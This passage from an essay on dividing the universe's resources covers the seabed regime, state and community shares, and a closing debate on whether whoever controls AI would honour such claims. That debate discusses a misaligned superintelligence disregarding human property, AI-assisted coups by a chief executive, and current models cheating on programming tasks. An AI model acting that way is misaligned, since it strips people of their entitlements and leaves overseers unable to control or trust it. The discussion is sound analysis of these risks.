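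## States as holders: the deep seabed and a US–China division

A public fund for the whole world would need an owner that could act for everybody. Governments have created such an owner for the minerals on the deep seabed. A diplomat proposed sharing those minerals almost sixty years ago, but nobody has received any money from them.

### The common heritage of mankind

On 1 November 1967, Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, spoke to the General Assembly about the ocean floor. Parts of it are covered in potato-sized rocks containing nickel, copper and cobalt, which only a few countries had any prospect of collecting. Pardo wanted these resources to benefit humanity as a whole, and poor countries in particular, as Cooper recounts in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report on how to share the proceeds.

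The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) put this idea into law for the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction, which is most of the seabed. Under the United Nations' *Principles Governing the Area*, no state, company or person may own or sell any of it, and all rights in its resources belong to "mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority exercises those rights on mankind's behalf and may let miners sell the minerals they bring up. The Moon Agreement also uses the Convention's phrase "common heritage of mankind", but countries never set up an authority for the Moon.

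The Authority must share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states and to peoples without full independence, but the convention doesn't define "equitably". Cooper suggests capping what each member state can claim, based on the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of its share of population and the inverse of its income per person, with an adjustment for vulnerability. Before that adjustment, a country with 100 times as many people as an equally poor neighbour could claim ten times as much money, or a tenth as much per person. A country with four times the income per person of another with the same population could claim half as much.

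In practice, the benefits for mankind would be grants to governments, which would have to submit acceptable proposals to get the money. Individuals would have no claim of their own. Only member states could apply, so people in the United States, Turkey and Iran, which have never joined, would have no government that could apply for them.

### How the rich countries changed the terms

President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its rules on mining. Germany and Britain stayed out too. By late 1993, sixty countries had ratified it, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all were developing countries with little money to run the Authority and little ability to mine the seabed. The International Seabed Authority (2002) credits "significant changes" to the mining rules with resolving the dispute in 1994. The table compares the original rules with those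 in the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994).

| Subject | 1982 rules | 1994 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company | Members had to finance its first mine | Members have no duty to finance it |
| Technology | Miners had to sell theirs to the Enterprise if it couldn't buy any elsewhere | The Enterprise buys on the open market, and the Authority can ask miners to help |
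| Output | Limits protected countries with mines on land | No such limits |
| Later changes | Three quarters of members could eventually change the system for everyone | That power no longer applies |

The 1994 agreement also gave the countries with the most at stake a strong position in the Authority's 36-member Council. Four seats go to major consumers of the minerals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters. Three members of any of these groups can block an important decision. If the Authority's technical commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of every group. Two of the four investors could therefore save a plan that all 34 other members opposed.

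The agreement reserves a seat among the consumers for the state that had the largest economy on the day the convention took effect. That state was the United States, which signed the agreement in 1994 but never took up the seat permanently because the Senate has not approved the treaty.

The principle of common heritage formally survived. The convention forbids amending its basic idea, and the 1994 agreement reaffirms it. But the countries with the money and technology to mine had removed most of the rules that would have helped others do so. Developing countries had far more votes in the United Nations, but those votes had little effect while the countries that could build the machines stayed out of the convention.

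### Nothing to share yet

The Authority had 172 members, including the European Union, in March 2026 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). It has issued 31 exploration contracts, as the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity notes in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), but none for commercial mining. More than 40 governments want a moratorium because of the possible damage to the ocean. The mining rules are unfinished, and the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that negotiations will continue into 2027.

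No mining revenue has therefore been shared with mankind so far, and members pay for the Authority. In July 2026 its finance committee recommended a budget of $30.7 million for the next two years. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), 49 members were at least two years behind with their payments, and six had never paid anything. The committee asked Cambodia, which had joined in February, for $953 towards the year's budget.

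The committee was still discussing whether to give money directly to states and whether to put conditions on how they spend it. According to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*, an article in the mining press, the Authority produced its first draft framework for sharing only in 2024. Early revenue would go first to the Authority's running costs and to developing countries whose own mines had suffered from seabed competition. Bombaka and Tippet conclude in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area* that current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries, while a few companies would receive most of the value. Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned their study, but anyone who expects a better result would still have to explain where the money to share would come from.

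### Mining without the Authority

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under American law, even outside American waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, soon announced that it would apply for permission through its US subsidiary. Two of its other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts from the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that the Authority began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking its rules, and that the two subsidiaries took the Authority to an international tribunal. The tribunal issued interim orders in July 2026 without deciding the case. Later that month the Authority extended the Nauru-sponsored contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI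 exploration contract* (2026). The company could therefore keep a contract under the international system while asking the United States for permission to mine outside it.

American officials have since certified the company's application for an exploration licence. Conservation groups sued in September, arguing that the government had withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second company, Deep Sea Minerals, had cleared an earlier step in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026). On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining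 Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

Later in November, the government also awarded its first leases for seabed exploration in its own federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026), or about 19 cents an acre. This suggests that a government may get very little for resources that hardly anyone is ready to use.

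The Authority has no ships to stop an American miner. Its members have promised not to recognise seabed mineral rights acquired outside the system, which might make the metal harder to sell. But in 2025 Korea Zinc, a refiner from a member state, invested $85.2 million in The Metals Company. A rule for space would have the same weakness if the only country able to launch the probes refused to join.

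Some philosophers still want to copy the seabed system. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, favours it for metals and ice that people might extract from the Moon and nearby asteroids within fifty years. The philosopher James Schwartz prefers to give states transferable mining rights, much as the International Telecommunication Union coordinates satellites' places in orbit. Ternier worries that such rights would let states appropriate resources that belong to everyone.

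Tonga's experience with satellites supports the worry that giving a small, poor country a valuable right may not benefit its people. In the late 1980s, Tonga asked for 16 orbital positions, many more than it could use, and ended up with at least six. The king's daughter held a large stake in the private company that leased them to foreign operators.

### Half each for the United States and China

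The epilogue of *AI 2040* gives claims on the universe to individuals rather than governments. But for more than a decade before that, the United States and China jointly control the world's supply of AI chips. Other countries eventually become what Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes this offer as a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country could do much with AI.

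Two governments in that position could easily decide to divide the stars between themselves, as Spain and Portugal divided the Americas. Alexander imagines that each country might give its AIs national values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs would then bargain over any conflicts. If a government chose its AIs' values, it would control the country's share of space no matter who legally owned it.

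The simplest bargain would give the United States and China ten billion galaxies each. The United States has about 345 million people, so its half would come to 29 galaxies per person, 12 times what each person would get if all the galaxies were divided equally among humanity. China has about 1.41 billion people, so its half would come to 7.1 galaxies per person, about three times an equal share. The other 6.5 billion people, 79% of humanity, would get nothing.

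The two countries could be a little more generous and still keep most of their share. If each gave up a tenth of its half, everyone else could have about 0.3 of a galaxy each, or some 30 billion stars, while Americans would still have 26 galaxies each. Three-tenths of a galaxy would be plenty for people with satiable preferences, but it is only an eighth of an equal share, and two governments would have decided how much everyone else should get.

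### Other splits between states

The table compares six ways to divide 20 billion galaxies between states. It assumes the United States produces 26% of world output and China 17%, roughly their shares at market exchange rates. The figures show galaxies per person, as if each government shared its holdings equally among its citizens.

| Rule | Each American | Each Chinese citizen | Average person elsewhere |
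| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two countries, half each | 29 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Two countries, by output | 35 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Two countries, by population | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| All states, by output | 15 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All states, one share each | 0.3 | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| All states, by population | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A division by output would mostly reward countries for being rich already. It also depends heavily on how economists measure output. If they adjust for the fact that goods cost less in China, the American share of world output falls to about 15% and the Chinese share rises to 20%. With that adjustment alone, the United States would receive 2.2 billion fewer galaxies.

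The date matters even more once AI speeds up growth. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, the American economy grows by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. Countries that expected a division by output would therefore have a strong reason to race ahead with AI, and the joint regime is supposed to prevent such a race.

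Giving each of the 193 members of the United Nations an equal share, about 104 million galaxies, would treat people very unequally. Tuvalu has roughly 10,000 people, so each could have more than 10,000 galaxies, while 14 Chinese citizens would have to share one. Countries would also have a reason to break up, because each new state would get its own share. The Soviet Union might have received a single share in 1990, but two years later 15 countries had replaced it. States can't multiply as fast as digital minds can, but a share that large would lead many regions to seek independence.

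Of the six divisions, only the one by population gives every country the same amount per person. This makes it by far the fairest, provided that governments pass the galaxies on to their people.

### Why states might hold the shares

States are useful because they can make agreements and keep them. Two governments, or even 193, can negotiate far more easily than 8.3 billion people can. States already have courts, police and diplomats, and under the Outer Space Treaty they are responsible for what their companies do in space. An individual who owned two galaxies would probably need a government's help to enforce a contract with a probe company.

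A state can also provide for people born after the division, since they normally become citizens at birth. Alaska's Native corporations, by contrast, had to vote on whether to admit afterborns. If a country kept its galaxies in a public fund, a child born a century later would have the same rights to it as every other citizen. Citizens could also vote to spend some of the fund on things that no individual would pay for alone, such as defence or research.

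These advantages are largest for nearby resources. A government can supervise a power station near the Sun, but almost no government will last long enough to receive anything from distant galaxies. People invented writing only about 5,000 years ago, and most of today's states didn't exist in 1900.

### Borders and autocrats

If the United States and China each took half the universe, the United States would hold 29 galaxies for a baby born in San Diego, while Mexico would hold none for a baby born the same day a few miles away in Tijuana. Neither baby did anything to deserve the difference. At $25,000 a galaxy, American citizenship would come with $725,000 worth of space, and existing citizens would have a strong reason to keep immigrants out, because each newcomer would reduce everyone else's share. The UN's refugee agency counts more than four million stateless people, who would have no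 government to claim a share for them under any of the six rules.

The political philosopher John Rawls defended a large role for countries in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined two countries that start out equally rich. One chooses to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a quieter pastoral life, and decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to help the second, since both had chosen freely. He thought rich countries should help poor ones build decent institutions, but needn't equalise wealth after that. He answered the complaint that borders are arbitrary by arguing that land deteriorates unless somebody in particular is responsible for looking after it.

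This may be a good reason to let countries keep what they later build with their galaxies. But it doesn't help decide who should get the galaxies in the first place, because no country's hard work or thrift produced them. Unvisited galaxies also don't need a government to keep them from deteriorating.

Charles Beitz's *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) offers a better guide to the first division. Beitz asked what rule people would choose for natural resources if they didn't know which country they belonged to. They would want to share resources between countries, in case their own had none. If the US and China split cosmic resources evenly, someone who didn't know their nationality would have a 79% chance of getting nothing. They would be unlikely to agree to that if the resources could be divided by population instead.

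The danger of autocracy may be worse than the unfairness of borders. If China's government owned ten billion galaxies, a few leaders could decide how vast numbers of future people lived, and the treaty would commit the United States to respecting that decision. On Earth, dictators die, soldiers change sides and neighbours sometimes intervene. A ruler with excellent medicine, AI soldiers and a guaranteed border might face none of these threats. Some American critics would reject such a deal. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) reports one reader's complaint that the scenario gives too little weight to Americans' hostility to Chinese authoritarianism.

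Nobody should give a government permanent title in the hope that all its future leaders will be kind, even though an autocrat might treat people reasonably well or leave most of the galaxies empty, and refusing any deal could lead to war. The American half wouldn't be safe either. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need people to work or fight for them. To reduce that risk, the essay suggests building AIs that obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and giving ordinary citizens superintelligent advisers.

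Thomas Pogge pointed out in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that other countries usually let whoever controls a government sell the nation's oil and minerals, even if they took power by force. The revenue pays for repression, and the prospect of getting it gives ambitious officers a reason to attempt a coup. A treaty that recognised states as the owners of galaxies would offer a much larger prize for seizing power.

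### Passing the shares on to citizens

A treaty could use states to carry out a division without making them the owners. Each government would help register its citizens and defend their claims, but the galaxies would belong to the citizens from the start. Other countries would refuse to recognise any sale of them by a government. Stateless people could register with an international body, which could also check that governments hadn't left out minorities or political opponents.

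Conditions on spending, like those the Authority's finance committee has discussed, would be a weaker safeguard. They work best when money arrives in instalments, because donors can stop paying a government that steals it. Pogge, who proposed a small charge on countries' use of natural resources to help the world's poor, would bypass corrupt governments where necessary. But once a government controls the probes bound for a distant galaxy, nobody can withhold that galaxy's resources from it.

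Staged release would restore some of that pressure. Suppose a treaty released a tenth of the galaxies at first and made later rounds depend on what happened to that tenth. If a government kept its citizens' galaxies for itself, an international registrar would assign the remaining nine tenths directly to the citizens. The withheld galaxies would have to stay reserved for that country's citizens, because if they went to the other superpower, each government would have a strong reason to accuse the other of cheating.

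A government could also leave its citizens as the legal owners but tax away their galaxies, or order everyone to dedicate them to the ruling party. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes making part of each individual's share inalienable. That would help here only if the state couldn't take that part through taxes or compulsory gifts. People could instruct their probes in secret, as they do when voting, so that officials couldn't punish them for their choices. Anyone who emigrated should be able to take their whole share with them, which would give even an autocrat some reason to treat people well enough that they stay.

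## Communities of shared values as holders

A right to emigrate with one's galaxies would help people whose government ignores their values, but only if another country suited them better. People who share a cause are usually scattered across the world. Buddhists, utilitarians and people who want to leave space wild would each be a minority in most states. Another proposal would therefore give galaxies to communities of shared values, which would use them to serve their members' idealized values.

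In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give examples of dividing the universe, often between groups with different moral views rather than between individuals or states. They don't draw up a plan for such a division. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, goes beyond groups and discusses dividing the universe between values, even when one person holds several of them.

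The best argument for community ownership is that individual owners might neglect something they all valued. Apart from that, it isn't obvious what community ownership would add if everybody already had 2.4 galaxies and could join any group they liked.

### Why individuals neglect what they share

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can use it for a private project, such as running simulated copies of themselves, or for something everyone values, such as a civilisation of happy people. Each person values their own private project a thousand times as much as the shared one, and nobody cares about anyone else's copies.

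Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. A galaxy full of copies is worth 1 to its owner, while a galaxy full of happy people is worth 0.001 to each of the million people. Everyone gets 1 if they all make copies, but 1,000 if they all fund happy civilisations, because each person then gets 0.001 from each of a million galaxies. The table shows what one person gets from each choice.

| One person's choice | Everyone else funds private projects | Everyone else funds the shared good |
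| --- | --- | --- |
| Private project | 1 | 1,000.999 |
| Shared good | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Whatever the others do, each person does slightly better by choosing the private project. If all million people choose it, each ends up with 1. Economists call this free-riding, and it is one reason governments pay for armies out of taxes instead of asking for donations. While a club can keep non-payers out of its swimming pool, nobody can stop them from being glad that a happy civilisation exists.

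The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls such things moral public goods. His post *Moral public goods* describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. If one noble gives away a dollar, the peasants get a dollar, but if a law takes a dollar from every noble, they get a thousand. A noble might therefore give nothing voluntarily and still support the law.

The less people care about a shared good, the more of them must take part for an agreement to be worthwhile. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* calculates that if people value a shared good at a fraction *m* of their private projects, an agreement needs at least 1/*m* people. If *m* is 1/1,000, then 1,000 people would break even, and 10,000 would each get 10 times the value they would get from private projects. Forethought thinks people might well value private projects thousands or millions of times as much as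 shared ones. Even then, an agreement among all 8.3 billion people could be worthwhile for goods that each of them barely cares about.

These results assume linear preferences. Forethought notes that people today tend to give away a fixed fraction of their income however much good a dollar does, and people who do this wouldn't give more if others agreed to match them. If private wants can be fully met, equal shares without an agreement could produce less of the shared good than a dictatorship. A dictator would soon run out of private uses for 20 billion galaxies and could put the rest toward the shared good, while 8.3 billion owners would each meet their own private wants first.

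### Contracts and taxes

The million owners could sign a contract that took effect only if everyone signed. Nobody could free-ride, because a single refusal would cancel the contract, but this also means that one stubborn or confused person could block it for everyone else.

A contract that needs only 90% of the signatures is less fragile, but people are again tempted to let others pay. Forethought models 1,000 people who value a shared good 1% as much as their private projects. If 900 sign, each pays $1 and gets something worth $9 to them, yet the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. In a version with 100 million people, each signer would get $900 of value for $1, but the contract would succeed only once in 100,000 attempts, because almost nobody would expect their own signature to make the difference.

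Advanced technology might make free-riding easier. Someone who expected such a contract could alter their own mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then leave them out, and other people would provide the good without their help. The organisers could announce that they would cancel the deal unless everyone who had ever cared took part, but people would then hurry to alter their minds before the announcement.

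Forethought also discusses a stranger remedy. If the universe is large enough to contain vast numbers of people who make decisions in much the same way, one person's choice to fund a shared good is evidence that the others will do the same. On some theories of rational choice, this gives each person a reason to contribute even without a contract. Those theories are controversial, so a rule for dividing galaxies shouldn't depend on them.

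Forethought tentatively prefers taxes. But a majority usually decides how to spend them, so people with unusual values pay for other people's shared goods while their own get no funding. Communities of shared values could help if the law required everyone to put part of their share into one but let them choose which.

Italy does something similar on a small scale. Taxpayers choose whether the state or one of several religious bodies gets 0.8% of their income tax. They pay the same amount whatever they choose, so nobody can save money by pretending to have no beliefs. In Germany, church members pay a surcharge of 8% or 9% on their income tax until they formally leave. More than 400,000 people left the German Catholic Church in 2023. Many had other reasons, but the German system gives members a financial incentive to leave, unlike Italy's.

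If the million owners had to pool half of each galaxy and all chose the same good, each would get 500 from the shared half and 0.5 from the private half. They would also need a rule against one-member communities, or everyone would found a community devoted to their own copies. A minimum membership of a million would prevent that and still allow thousands of different communities.

People might still choose fairly narrow causes. Suppose someone values their nation's glory 100 times as much as a good that everyone shares. They would rather pool resources with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people worldwide, because a tenth of the resources would go to something they value 100 times as much. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that a larger population makes such side deals more likely, but its example doesn't support this. In the example, twenty people, two from each of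 ten nations, value national glory at 80% of their private projects and a universal good at 11%. According to the essay, they would pair off by nation, but each would then get only 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, compared with 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 if all twenty pooled. Doubling every nation's population also doubles the worldwide pool, so a nation's size matters only relative to the world's.

Communities can also use pooled resources for the wrong things. Forethought warns that people might cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave huge regions empty that someone could have filled with good lives. It adds that a group with one shared goal is easier to threaten, because an extortionist needs to find only one thing that all its members would hate. These are good reasons to limit how much of their share people pool, and to apply the universal rights to communities as strictly as to individuals.

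### How much each community should get

Suppose 100 people are dividing 100 galaxies. Sixty want cathedrals, thirty want gardens and ten want observatories. If every view has equal weight, each view gets a third of the galaxies, so each supporter of observatories gets six times as much as each supporter of cathedrals.

The sixty then have an incentive to split into separate groups. If half of them say they want Gothic cathedrals and half say they want Baroque ones, there are four views instead of three, and cathedrals' share of the galaxies rises from a third to a half.

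| Rule | Cathedrals | Gardens | Observatories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight per view | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Equal weight, after the largest group splits | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Weight by number of adherents | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Weight by adherents, after the largest group splits | 60 | 30 | 10 |

If each of the sixty adopted a different style, they would hold 60 of the 62 views and get 97% of the galaxies. If the other forty did the same, there would be 100 views and each person would get one galaxy, so equal weight per view would become equal weight per person. Officials could prevent this only by ruling on which differences count. They would have to decide, for example, whether Catholics and Protestants hold one view or two, and billions of galaxies would depend on the answer.

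Weighting each community's share by its number of adherents avoids the problem because it is the same as giving each person one galaxy and letting people pool them. Sixty people have sixty galaxies between them whether they form one community or two, so nobody needs an official list of views.

In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) study similar choices, such as how a town should divide a budget among projects that each resident either likes or dislikes. They start from the idea that each of *n* people owns 1/*n* of the decision, so a group of like-minded people should have influence in proportion to its size. One rule they favour maximises the product of everyone's satisfaction. If cathedrals, gardens and observatories get fractions *c*, *g* and *o* of the galaxies, the product is *c*⁶⁰*g*³⁰*o*¹⁰, which is largest when the fractions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

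Another of their rules helps the least satisfied people first. It gives each use a third and counts any group that agrees as one person, so the result would be the same if 59 of the cathedral supporters didn't take part. Aziz and colleagues think this suits a club offering important training to its members but not a town dividing a budget, and dividing galaxies seems much more like dividing a budget.

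Giving more galaxies to people who report stronger convictions would encourage exaggeration, even though it might seem fairer. Suppose everyone rates their own conviction out of 10, and each view gets galaxies in proportion to its total. If the supporters of observatories say 10 and everybody else says 5, observatories get 100 of the 550 points, and so about 18 galaxies instead of 10. The others would soon say 10 as well, and the division would go back to 60, 30 and 10.

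Even honest answers would be hard to compare. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a moral theory can gain influence by measuring value in smaller units, which makes its numbers bigger. The paper suggests giving each theory the same budget of votes, then scaling the votes by how likely the theory is to be correct. In its experiments, AI agents representing different theories voted on what to do about a runaway trolley. Each agent used all its votes when there was only one decision, however little was at stake, but would save votes for a second decision if the first mattered less. Equal tokens in a galaxy auction would work much the same way.

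A community's weight could also depend on whether its values are right. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a "moral parliament" in which an AI gives each moral theory delegates according to how likely it is to be true. This could help a single decision-maker who is unsure what to do. It is much less suited to dividing property between people who disagree, because somebody has to set the probabilities. If an AI gave observatories an 80% chance of being the best use of a galaxy, the other ninety people would have little reason to accept the result.

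A better argument for protecting small communities is that one of them may have noticed something important that everyone else has missed. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that the holders of rare values could develop the best case for them and persuade others. But they wouldn't need extra weight to do this. A community of 10,000 people would have about 24,000 galaxies if its members pooled equal shares.

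### Joining and leaving

When members bring their own shares, a community doesn't have to test whether they are sincere. If someone joins a community devoted to observatories without caring about them, the astronomers still gain that person's galaxy.

Newcomers could still take over a community that decides by majority vote. If twenty supporters of cathedrals joined the ten astronomers, they could vote to spend all thirty galaxies on cathedrals. A right to leave with one's share would make this pointless, because the astronomers would leave with their ten galaxies. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) uses a formal test based on the same idea, called core fair share. A division fails if some group could do better by spending its proportional share of the budget separately, even if everyone else spent the rest in the worst possible way for that group.

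Without such a right, people can lose everything when they change their minds. Hutterites are Christians who own almost everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), several men had been expelled from their Hutterite colony in Manitoba after they joined another church. Canada's Supreme Court decided that they had no claim to the colony's property because they had agreed to its rules. Someone raised in a community that owned galaxies on those terms would have to give up their share if their conscience led them to other beliefs.

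A whole community can change its mind too. Forethought mentions the Mormon Church, whose president, Wilford Woodruff, announced in 1890 that God had told him to prohibit polygamy. The US government had been pressing the church to do so for years, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If the church had owned a galaxy, a believer in polygamy could have argued that the galaxy belonged to those who kept the original faith.

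A British court once accepted an argument like this. In 1900 most of the Free Church of Scotland merged with another church, and fewer than thirty ministers stayed out. They sued, and in 1904 the House of Lords awarded them all the old church's property because they had kept its founding doctrines. They couldn't have used it all, and Parliament passed a law the next year to divide it more sensibly. If each member's share had been recorded from the start, each side could have kept its own members' shares when the church split.

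A right to leave creates a problem for pooling, because someone could leave, spend their galaxy on copies of themselves and still enjoy the shared good that the others fund. The solution is to let people leave any community if their values change, but require them to move the pooled part of their share to another one.

People would also have to leave a community before its probes launched, because nobody on Earth could take a galaxy away from the community once the probe sent there was out of contact.

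### Children and people with several values

A newborn doesn't yet share a community's values, so a community shouldn't count its members' children. If it could, it would gain galaxies by having more children, as a growing group would under an open roll. If a child is entitled to a share, that share should be held in trust, outside any community's control, until the child is old enough to choose. Parents could still teach their children their own values, but they couldn't commit the children's galaxies on their behalf.

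Most adults care about several things and would have to split their share among them. *Stratified Utopia* describes its author's ordinary wants, such as parties, friends and raising children, alongside more exotic ones, such as maximising wellbeing across the universe. Satisfying the ordinary wants takes resources close to home, and some are tied to a particular place, as a pilgrim wouldn't be satisfied by a replica of Mecca in another galaxy. Distant galaxies are much more useful for the exotic wants. A person could therefore keep a few nearby stars for private use and pool everything else. This arrangement fits well with a minimum holding that nobody may sell.

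*Stratified Utopia* gives this kind of outcome only about a 5% chance. One reason is that ordinary wants may grow. A person who wants to be richer than the neighbours might go after distant galaxies too, although the essay predicts that people would mostly compete over expensive nearby stars. It also warns against acting only on the view a person finds most likely, because someone who was 51% sure that exotic values were right would then give them everything.

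Communities also need to be careful about how they ask people what they like, because people can sometimes gain by lying. In an example adapted from *Fair mixing*, Ann likes gardens and libraries, Ben likes only libraries, and Cara likes only temples. A rule that helps the least satisfied first gives half of the resources to libraries and half to temples, so each person likes half of the result. If Ann pretends to like only gardens, each use gets a third, and Ann actually likes two thirds of the result. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof that no rule can be fully efficient, ensure that nobody gains by lying, and guarantee each person a fair share. Letting people divide their own shares doesn't solve this problem, because Ann could still put her whole share into gardens and leave the libraries to Ben.

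### Present or idealized values

Communities are supposed to serve people's idealized values, but nobody yet knows their own. An AI might predict that twenty of the sixty cathedral supporters would prefer gardens after a thousand years of thought. Assigning those twenty to the gardeners now would give gardens 50 galaxies and cathedrals 40. The twenty could reasonably object that an AI had taken their galaxies and given them to people they disagreed with.

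People might not want to follow their own idealized values. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, this person might conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, but few people would cancel the present because of that. People today might also be unable to follow the arguments for those values, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. *Stratified Utopia* similarly argues that people who want to protect their families would resist any process of reflection that might weaken that desire.

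Some people would also accept only a limited kind of reflection. A believer might ask an AI to work out what their scripture implies, but not whether it is true. Two people who belong to the same church today could therefore have very different idealized values.

It therefore seems best to let people choose a community based on their present values, then give them time and good advice before the choice becomes final. *How to make the future better* recommends explicitly temporary commitments when people don't yet know enough to make permanent ones. It quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. It also points to Intelsat, whose members joined under interim agreements and began to negotiate permanent ones five years later. Knowing that the first terms would expire helped persuade countries other than the United States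 to join.

Communities could do the same by asking all members to choose again every 19 years until the probes leave. Each extra round would put only about 57 galaxies out of reach.

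## Would those who control AI accept a division?

Every rule for dividing the universe needs the consent of whoever could ignore it, whether that is a government, a company or the AI itself. For example, people can't choose a new community every 19 years if someone has already launched the probes without asking them. In early 2026, writers on AI argued online about whether anyone powerful enough to ignore such a rule would respect a human's claim to a galaxy.

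### The dispute over owning galaxies

Trammell and Patel had argued that whoever was richest when AI replaced labour could end up owning nearly everything. Simon Lermen objected that those people would probably own nothing. In Lermen's view, a property right is an entry in a government database, and it means something only while somebody powerful enforces it. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but Spain had the stronger army and took it. A superintelligence would be stronger than any government. If it had goals of its own, Lermen sees little reason to expect it to give the universe to the less intelligent species that built it. Several AIs might respect one another's property, as countries respect one another's borders, without respecting humans' property.

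Shareholders might do no better if the AI obeyed a human. Lermen doubts that a chief executive with a personally loyal superintelligence would step down because the board had a legal right to demand it. And an AI that really cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it was built.

Scott Alexander replied that property rights might not survive, but that their survival was one of several outcomes worth considering. He agreed that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. But AI companies publish specifications for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. Alexander expects future specifications to tell AIs to serve users, obey national law and defer to some kind of board, which the government would eventually join. A chief executive who wanted to change this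 would have to get past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government, and would risk prison when they could become a trillionaire without trying. Future institutions could then develop from today's, and money might keep its value partly because nobody had time to replace it.

Other participants pointed out that a chief executive could fill the board with allies and take control through small steps that each looked harmless. The whole company might also agree to favour itself over everyone else. And training a model on a specification doesn't guarantee that it will comply, since current models still cheat on programming tasks. Alexander answered that OpenAI's safety researchers had repeatedly quit, criticised its chief executive and founded competitors, which suggests that its staff wouldn't readily join a coup. That is a fair point while a company needs its staff,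 but it will be weaker once AIs do most of the work, because fewer people will be in a position to refuse.

In *Dos Capital* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, but lists several unstated ones. Humans must survive and remain the main owners of capital. They must invest sensibly even though AIs can outthink them. Governments must respect private claims of any size indefinitely, yet still be able to tax them. Property for AIs is a particular problem, because AIs will struggle to run an economy if they can't own anything, but if they can, the best investors among them will gradually acquire everything. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

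If Lermen is right about misaligned AI, no entitlement rule will matter. If Lermen is right about the chief executive, a legal title will matter only if the person in control chooses to honour it. On Alexander's view, the law matters a great deal, so people who want equal shares would need to put them into law, and into the AIs' specifications, before superintelligence arrives. Otherwise, law-abiding AIs might protect the shareholders' claims. Mowshowitz's list suggests that, besides a register of owners, people would need trustworthy advisers, limits on what AIs could acquire, and someone to enforce their claims.

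These doubts weaken claims based on company shares the most, because those claims depend on today's titles surviving. An equal division would create new titles, but they would need just as much protection, so every owner has a strong interest in AI safety. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will ignore all human claims. For someone with two galaxies and linear preferences, reducing that chance to 40% would be as valuable as a claim to another 0.4 of a galaxy.

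### Bargaining between two powers

Suppose humans keep control of AI, and two governments each control some of it. What they will accept depends on their disagreement points, which are what each would get without a deal. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). If a deal is worth *u*₁ and *u*₂ to the two sides, and their disagreement points are *d*₁ and *d*₂, they choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

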